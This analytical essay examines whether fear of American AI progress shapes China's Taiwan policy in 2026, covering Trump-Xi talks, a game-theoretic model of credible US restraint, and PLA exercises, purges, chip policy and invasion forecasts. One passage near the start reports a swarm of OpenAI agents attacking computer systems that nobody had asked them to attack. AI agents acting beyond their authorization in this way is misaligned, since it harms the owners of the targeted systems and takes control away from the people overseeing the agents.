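Trump and Xi discussed AI at three meetings in 2026. At their May meeting in Beijing, they told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, CNAS reported. By September, fears of a catastrophe had put AI at the top of their agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). At the September meeting, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, the Hong Kong China News Agency reported. Amodei, who had just angered Beijing, welcomed the channel in his November essay.

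The incident channel could be useful in a crisis over Taiwan. Amodei's September essay describes a recent case of a swarm of OpenAI agents attacking computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. If something similar hit a Chinese military network during a standoff, commanders might take it for the start of an American assault. A quick explanation through the channel could prevent retaliation if Beijing believed it. The channel would do much less to ease Beijing's fear of what the United States will deliberately do later.

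The September summit also tested how Beijing reacts to American language. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that Trump has been trying to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the federal government, and that American officials consistently used the new term when briefing reporters on the summit. A nervous government might have taken the change as an announcement that the United States was about to build superintelligence as researchers define it.

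The Chinese foreign ministry said it respected the American choice of a new name for artificial intelligence. In Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), the spokesperson adds that AI is still advancing and that governments can seek consensus as it does. Beijing seems to have treated the new name as a matter of style. This is slight evidence that Chinese officials don't take every American phrase about AI literally, although they also had a successful summit to protect.

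The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China, in its account of the meeting, called for keeping AI under human control. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said they had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

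Patell and Guest would class most of this as "cheap talk", meaning promises that a dishonest government can make as easily as an honest one. They still see some value in regular meetings, which give Beijing repeated evidence about American aims and let Washington find out whether China believes its assurances before it is too late to offer better ones. But the publicly announced subjects of the talks are incidents, shared risks and human control. Neither government has said that the talks cover what a much stronger United States would do about Taiwan.

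### Making a promise of restraint believable

*Demonstrating Restraint*, by Patell and Guest, is the most detailed attempt to work out how the United States could promise not to exploit a decisive lead in AI. Such a promise faces the commitment problem, since the United States would have to keep its word after AI had made it powerful enough to break it. In the paper's simple model, the United States makes a promise and China then decides whether to attack. If China doesn't attack, the United States gets AI powerful enough to dominate China.

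In an invented example, an aggressive American government would gain 10 by dominating China, and each country would lose 4 in a preventive war. The United States can back a promise not to dominate China either with a sacrifice it makes immediately, whatever it does later, or with a penalty it suffers only if it breaks the promise.

| What backs the promise | Value to the US of keeping it | Value to the US of breaking it |
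|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10 |
| A price of 3, paid immediately | −3 | 7 |
| A price of 12, paid immediately | −12 | −2 |
| A penalty of 3 for breaking it | 0 | 7 |
| A penalty of 12 for breaking it | 0 | −2 |

Only the last promise would hold. Paying a large sum in advance gives the United States no reason to keep its word, because the money is gone whether or not it does. The payment doesn't prove good intentions either, because even in the third row an aggressive government would rather pay 12, wait and then dominate China, ending up with −2, than reveal its plans and lose 4 in a war.

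A sufficiently large penalty is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if the United States gained from it, and other countries would have little leverage over a state with overwhelming power. Patell and Guest therefore consider some drastic arrangements:

- The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its promise.
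- It could build "active shields", weapons that physically cannot fire unless an enemy has attacked.
- It could install a switch that automatically cut the power to important military data centers if sensors detected an American first strike.

Each of these limits has serious flaws. A government with powerful AI might take its chips back by force, fool the sensors, or secretly build other weapons without the safeguards. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept them today.

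They also suggest measures Washington could take sooner, such as requiring presidents to consult Congress before a first strike and allowing fewer exceptions to the rules on reporting covert operations. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their AI should behave. These would be weak commitments on their own. The Trump administration maintained that it didn't need Congress's approval to bomb Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, so Beijing would have reason to doubt that a consultation rule would restrain a president. New rules for AI-designed weapons might even alarm China, which could take them as a sign that such weapons were coming.

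Weak commitments could still be enough if China is unsure what the United States would do. In the same example, suppose China would lose 20 if the United States dominated it. China would then attack only if it saw more than a 20% chance of being dominated, because a 20% chance of losing 20 is as bad as a certain loss of 4. Commitments that lowered its estimate from 25% to 15% would prevent the war, even though an aggressive president could still break them.

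The promise might also not have to last long, because, as Patell and Guest point out, China may need reassurance only until it catches up. For a country less than a year behind, restraint credible for two or three years might be enough. Amodei's plan would make this harder, because if the American lead kept growing for three to five years, the promise would have to last at least as long. Export controls may still be worth having, but they make reassurance more difficult.

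A promise that covers only China's survival doesn't address Taiwan, and some of the proposals could make the problem there worse. An active shield would reassure Beijing that the United States couldn't strike first. But if American forces deployed such weapons around Taiwan, they could fire them as soon as an invasion began. For example, a missile programmed to disable itself over mainland China could still sink landing ships in the strait.

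To address Beijing's fear of losing Taiwan for good, Washington could promise not to recognize the island as a separate country and agree to a penalty for breaking that promise, such as forfeiting the chips it kept abroad. This would give a future president a concrete reason to leave Taiwan's status alone. It would not bind Taiwan's voters, who could choose formal independence once they no longer feared an invasion.

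## What Beijing has done

If fear of American AGI were making Beijing hurry, the PLA might mobilize at unusual times of year, the government might stockpile fuel and foreign chips, and Xi might set new deadlines soon after big American advances in AI. If Beijing were waiting, it would invest in its own chips, spread AI through its economy and military, and keep its pressure on Taiwan below the level that would start a war. If AI had little to do with Taiwan policy, China's behavior should follow elections, arms sales, summits and the PLA's training calendar.

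### Exercises around Taiwan

China launched Justice Mission 2025, its most recent named exercise against Taiwan, on December 29, 2025, and set up exclusion zones at sea and in the air (Erickson 2025, *The Pentagon's New China Report*). The exercise began days after the United States announced an arms package for the island (Deseret News 2026).

China held a larger operation in early November 2026, without naming or announcing it. Lee and Blanchard (2026), in *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in ‘silent intimidation’ of Taiwan, officials say*, quote a senior Taiwanese security official who said that China had massed more than 100 navy and coast guard vessels at one point. The ships came from three of the PLA's regional commands and practiced attacks on foreign forces and on cities, including Taiwan's. The official thought they were rehearsing a blockade and wider operations across the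 western Pacific.

An army preparing for an early war would hold exercises like these, but they also have ordinary explanations. China usually drills late in the year, when the weather is calmer, and Xi was about to host Trump and other leaders in Shenzhen. A foreign intelligence source told Reuters that staying silent let Beijing apply pressure without a diplomatic backlash. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says Taiwan ‘reunification’ must happen as history cannot be stopped* (2026), Xi called unification an "unwavering historical mission" on November 12, while many of the ships were still at sea, but spoke only of achieving it peacefully. His warning to Trump in May was also political. He called Taiwan the most important issue between the two countries and said that mishandling it could lead to conflict.

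China has been sending more ships but fewer aircraft. *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026) reports 294 Chinese military flights around Taiwan in November, the most in any month of 2026 but 27% fewer than in November 2025 and 30% fewer than in November 2024. Warships averaged 7.67 a day, also the highest figure of the year. Naval patrols began increasing before the current excitement about AI. Taiwan's defense ministry dates China's regular combat readiness patrols to August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release. It said in June 2026 that the daily number of warships had since risen from three or four to six or seven, according to Focus Taiwan's Japanese edition.

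### Do the exercises follow AI news?

Nobody appears to have published a systematic comparison of Chinese military activity with advances in AI. A rough check of 2026 shows no clear link.

The November operation started too early to be a response to that month's AI news. China had more than 50 vessels spread between southern Japan and the Philippines by late October, according to Reuters' *Taiwan flags ‘obvious’ threat from 50 Chinese vessels* (2026). The busiest day for aircraft was November 2, with 49. The AI Futures Project published its much shorter timelines on November 10, in a week when the fleet was shrinking. The PLA flew a joint patrol near Taiwan on November 21, two days after Washington restricted Chinese companies' use of foreign data centers, but the timing looks routine because it flew similar patrols on November 4, 12 and 27.

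Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on July 16 should have made Beijing less afraid of falling behind, so if that fear drives military pressure on Taiwan, the pressure should have eased afterward. Flights did fall by a third, from 260 in July to 173 in August, but they had been just as low in March, months before the release, and were back up to 255 by September. Focus Taiwan's *China military activity rises in Western Pacific* (2026) also reports that Taiwanese intelligence had tied July's increase in naval activity to the start of the PLA's peak exercise season.

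Politics may have had a clearer effect on the number of flights. During the seven days around the Shenzhen summit, Taiwan counted an average of only four aircraft a day. November 28, the day of Taiwan's local elections, was the only day that month when it counted none. Beijing may have held back to avoid spoiling the summit or helping the ruling party, although weather or chance could explain a single day without flights.

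This check is limited because AI companies release new models so often that almost any burst of military activity will follow a release within a few weeks. Flights are also a poor measure of preparation for an invasion, which would show up more clearly in fuel depots, military hospitals and requisitioned ferries. China did add heavily to its oil reserves in 2025, but oil was cheap that year, which may explain the purchases.

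### A growing arsenal and missing generals

Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Pacific, said on December 5 that in the past 18 months China had added more than 30 warships, 200 modern fighters and over 800 ballistic missiles. He called this year's training China's largest ever and said it had come later than usual because of the weather and a meeting of the party's Central Committee (Altman (2026), in *China’s Confidence It Can Take Taiwan Is Growing*). A consultancy estimates that China now spends more each year on military equipment than the United States does (CBS News, *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*).

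Large warships take years to build, so Beijing probably ordered most of the new ones before the AI advances of 2025 and 2026. The same is true of the landing ships and mobile piers that a US congressional commission described in 2025. Factories can increase missile production faster, so a sudden jump in missile orders would be a better sign of new urgency. At the current pace, China gains a good deal of firepower each year it waits, though Taiwan and the United States are also adding weapons.

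Paparo distinguishes between a "war of necessity", for which the PLA has always kept itself ready, and a "war of choice", for which it has been trying to become ready. An attack meant to preempt American AGI would be a war of choice, so Xi would need forces that met that higher standard of readiness and generals he trusted to tell him whether they did.

Xi has been removing senior officers. In October 2025 the party expelled nine, including He Weidong, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission. In January 2026 the defense ministry announced an investigation of the other vice chairman, Zhang Youxia, then the PLA's most senior general. The Pentagon's latest annual report on China's military, from December 2025, also lists previously undisclosed removals (Erickson 2025, *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*).

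A leader who expected to fight within a year would normally keep his experienced commanders, so the purges are modest evidence against a rush to war. But Xi might have removed these officers because he thought they were exaggerating the PLA's readiness or would resist an order to attack, and their replacements may be more reluctant to tell him that an invasion would fail. The buildup has also continued without them. *Latest Pentagon Report* (Erickson, 2026) describes disruption alongside progress, with the Taiwan deadline still in place.

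### Chips and rare earths

Beijing has been reducing its reliance on foreign chips. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had ordered data centers with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Those less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed (Goreja, *China bans foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres amid US tensions*).

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that regulators led by the commerce ministry were considering export controls on Chinese AI models and chip technology. One aim was to stop Western companies from acquiring China's leading start-ups, according to The Standard's *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips FT reports*. The regulators also asked whether to bar foreign manufacturers such as TSMC from making advanced chips designed by Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance (TechRepublic's *China Considers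 Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*). The Next Web's *China weighs export controls on its own AI models and chips* reports that officials had made no decisions and had no timeline.

China could be reducing its reliance on TSMC to prepare for an attack, but these measures would leave it with less compute now in exchange for a stronger chip industry later. A government planning to cut off Taiwan's chips within a year or two would do better to stockpile as many as it could first. The measures therefore fit waiting better than an early attack, though Beijing might also want them because it doesn't trust Washington to keep allowing chip sales.

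China's handling of rare earths is also weak evidence that it doesn't expect war soon. It restricted exports in 2025, but after Trump and Xi met in October, it suspended the widest controls for a year. A government expecting war soon would have had good reason to keep American weapons makers short of rare-earth magnets. Beijing seems to have used the controls mainly to bargain.

### How soon officials and analysts expect an attack

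The Pentagon's December 2025 report focuses on the capabilities the PLA is trying to develop. According to Breaking Defense (2025), it describes China as well on its way to being able to win a "strategic decisive victory" over Taiwan by 2027 if Xi orders it. Army Times (2026) reported that the PLA was refining options to take the island by "brute force" if needed. According to the Taipei Times, the Pentagon thought Beijing could eventually see a full invasion as the only "prudent" way to unify, but that Chinese leaders remained unsure the PLA could seize Taiwan while holding off the United States.

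In their March 2026 threat assessment, US intelligence agencies wrote that Beijing's leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion" in 2027 and have no "fixed timeline for achieving unification". They added that Chinese officials see an invasion as "extremely challenging", with "a high risk of failure", as the Arms Control Association notes. The agencies expected Beijing to weigh the PLA's readiness, politics in Taiwan and whether the United States would intervene. AI could affect both the PLA's readiness and the American decision, but the agencies, who discussed AI at length elsewhere in the assessment, didn't connect it with the timing of an attack. They also thought Beijing sometimes eased tensions with Washington to gain time to grow stronger, which is close to the argument that China would wait.

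The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argues that the agencies understated China's Taiwan strategy, and The Washington Times (2026) wrote that they had minimized the threat. The agencies also qualified their judgment with the word "currently." They wrote before most of the year's progress in AI, and Xi could have changed his mind since.

On October 27, General Ronald Clark, commander of US Army Pacific, answered "yes" when asked whether the 2027 timeline was still relevant to his command. Clark had helped prepare the 2021 testimony that made the date famous. According to *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?*, he meant a deadline for American preparedness, not a forecast of war. His soldiers are moving equipment and supplies to islands closer to China. If Beijing expects this to make an invasion harder after 2027, it has a reason to attack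 sooner that doesn't depend on AGI.

Philip Davidson, the retired admiral who gave that testimony, now hopes he was wrong. He said in November that several developments since 2021 could change his projection, but he still wanted Washington to deliver weapons to Taiwan before any invasion (Altman (2026), *‘Davidson Window’ Admiral Hopes He Was Wrong*). Paparo also does not treat 2027 as a date for war. He pays more attention to China's confidence, which he thinks is growing.

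Yun Sun, a specialist on Chinese foreign policy, saw a higher near-term risk. In *A Perfect Storm for Taiwan in 2026?* (January 2026), she argued that China's policy community had become convinced in 2025 that unification would happen, perhaps soon if Taiwan provoked Beijing. The main reason was a perception that Trump had little interest in defending Taiwan. Xi's determination and the falling popularity of Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, also contributed. She thought China saw an opportunity that might not come again, but found action in 2027 hard to imagine because the party wants stability in a congress year.

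Sun's argument has the same structure as the early-action argument, except that American politics would close the window. If China attacked while Trump was still president, her argument could explain the timing without reference to AI. One part of it has weakened since January, because Lai's party won 10 of Taiwan's 22 top local posts in November, up from five in 2022, and he no longer looks like a leader in steady decline. But Ha (2026), in *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026*, thinks the result makes another victory for the party more likely in the 2028 national elections, and US officials have said that such a victory might lead Beijing to consider force.

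In *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war*, an October essay for Fortune, Ningrong Liu (2026) argues that many observers exaggerate the danger. Liu grew up in Fujian, the province facing Taiwan, and points to its construction boom as evidence of Beijing's patience. An airport is expanding three kilometers from Taiwanese-held Kinmen, new high-speed railways run along the coast, and the government subsidizes companies that hire young Taiwanese. The airport would be an easy target, so the construction is fair evidence that Beijing did not intend a war when it planned the projects, although the railways could also carry troops. It is weaker evidence about a decision Xi might make suddenly after an American breakthrough.

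### Telling the arguments apart

Almost everything Beijing has done fits more than one explanation:

| Conduct | If Beijing feared American AGI | If it was waiting | If AI mattered little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large exercises late in the year | Rehearsal for an early attack | Pressure now and practice for later | The training season and the Shenzhen summit |
| More ships and missiles | A rush to be ready | Better odds in a later war | A buildup that Xi ordered years ago |
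| Purges of generals | Removing men who might refuse to attack | Accepting disruption now for a better army later | Corruption and distrust |
| Less use of foreign chips | Limiting the damage from a war | Building an independent industry | A response to American export controls |

Evidence like this should hardly change anyone's mind. Suppose, as an invented example, that an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that fear of AGI is driving Beijing's Taiwan policy. If large exercises were 95% likely with that fear and 85% likely without it, seeing them should raise the estimate only to about 11%. A new PLA deadline that cited American AI would be much stronger evidence. Suppose the public had a 30% chance of learning of such a deadline if the fear was driving policy, and a 1% chance of hearing a false report of one if it wasn't. A credible report would raise the estimate from 10% to about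 77%. Hearing nothing would lower it only to about 7%, because Beijing could keep a deadline secret.

A few other signs would help separate the explanations, and no public evidence of them had emerged by early December 2026:

- **Hoarding foreign chips.** If Beijing bought and stored far more chips than its data centers could use, it might be preparing to cut off Taiwan's production. Fear of new export controls could cause some hoarding too, so the sign would be stronger if China was also preparing its forces.
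- **Practice attacks on chip plants.** Drills against TSMC's factories, or the power stations that supply them, would suggest a wish to slow American AI. Landing exercises wouldn't, because China would need them for any invasion.
- **Mobilization soon after an American breakthrough.** This would be most telling at an unusual time of year, with no election, arms sale or summit to explain it.
- **A bargain that links AI and Taiwan.** If Beijing offered restraint over the island in return for limits on American AI, it would show that Chinese leaders connected the two.
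- **A later readiness date.** If Xi gave the PLA more time because he expected Chinese AI to improve its chances, that would be strong evidence for waiting. A delay that he blamed on corruption would be much weaker evidence, since he might have wanted to attack sooner and found that he couldn't.
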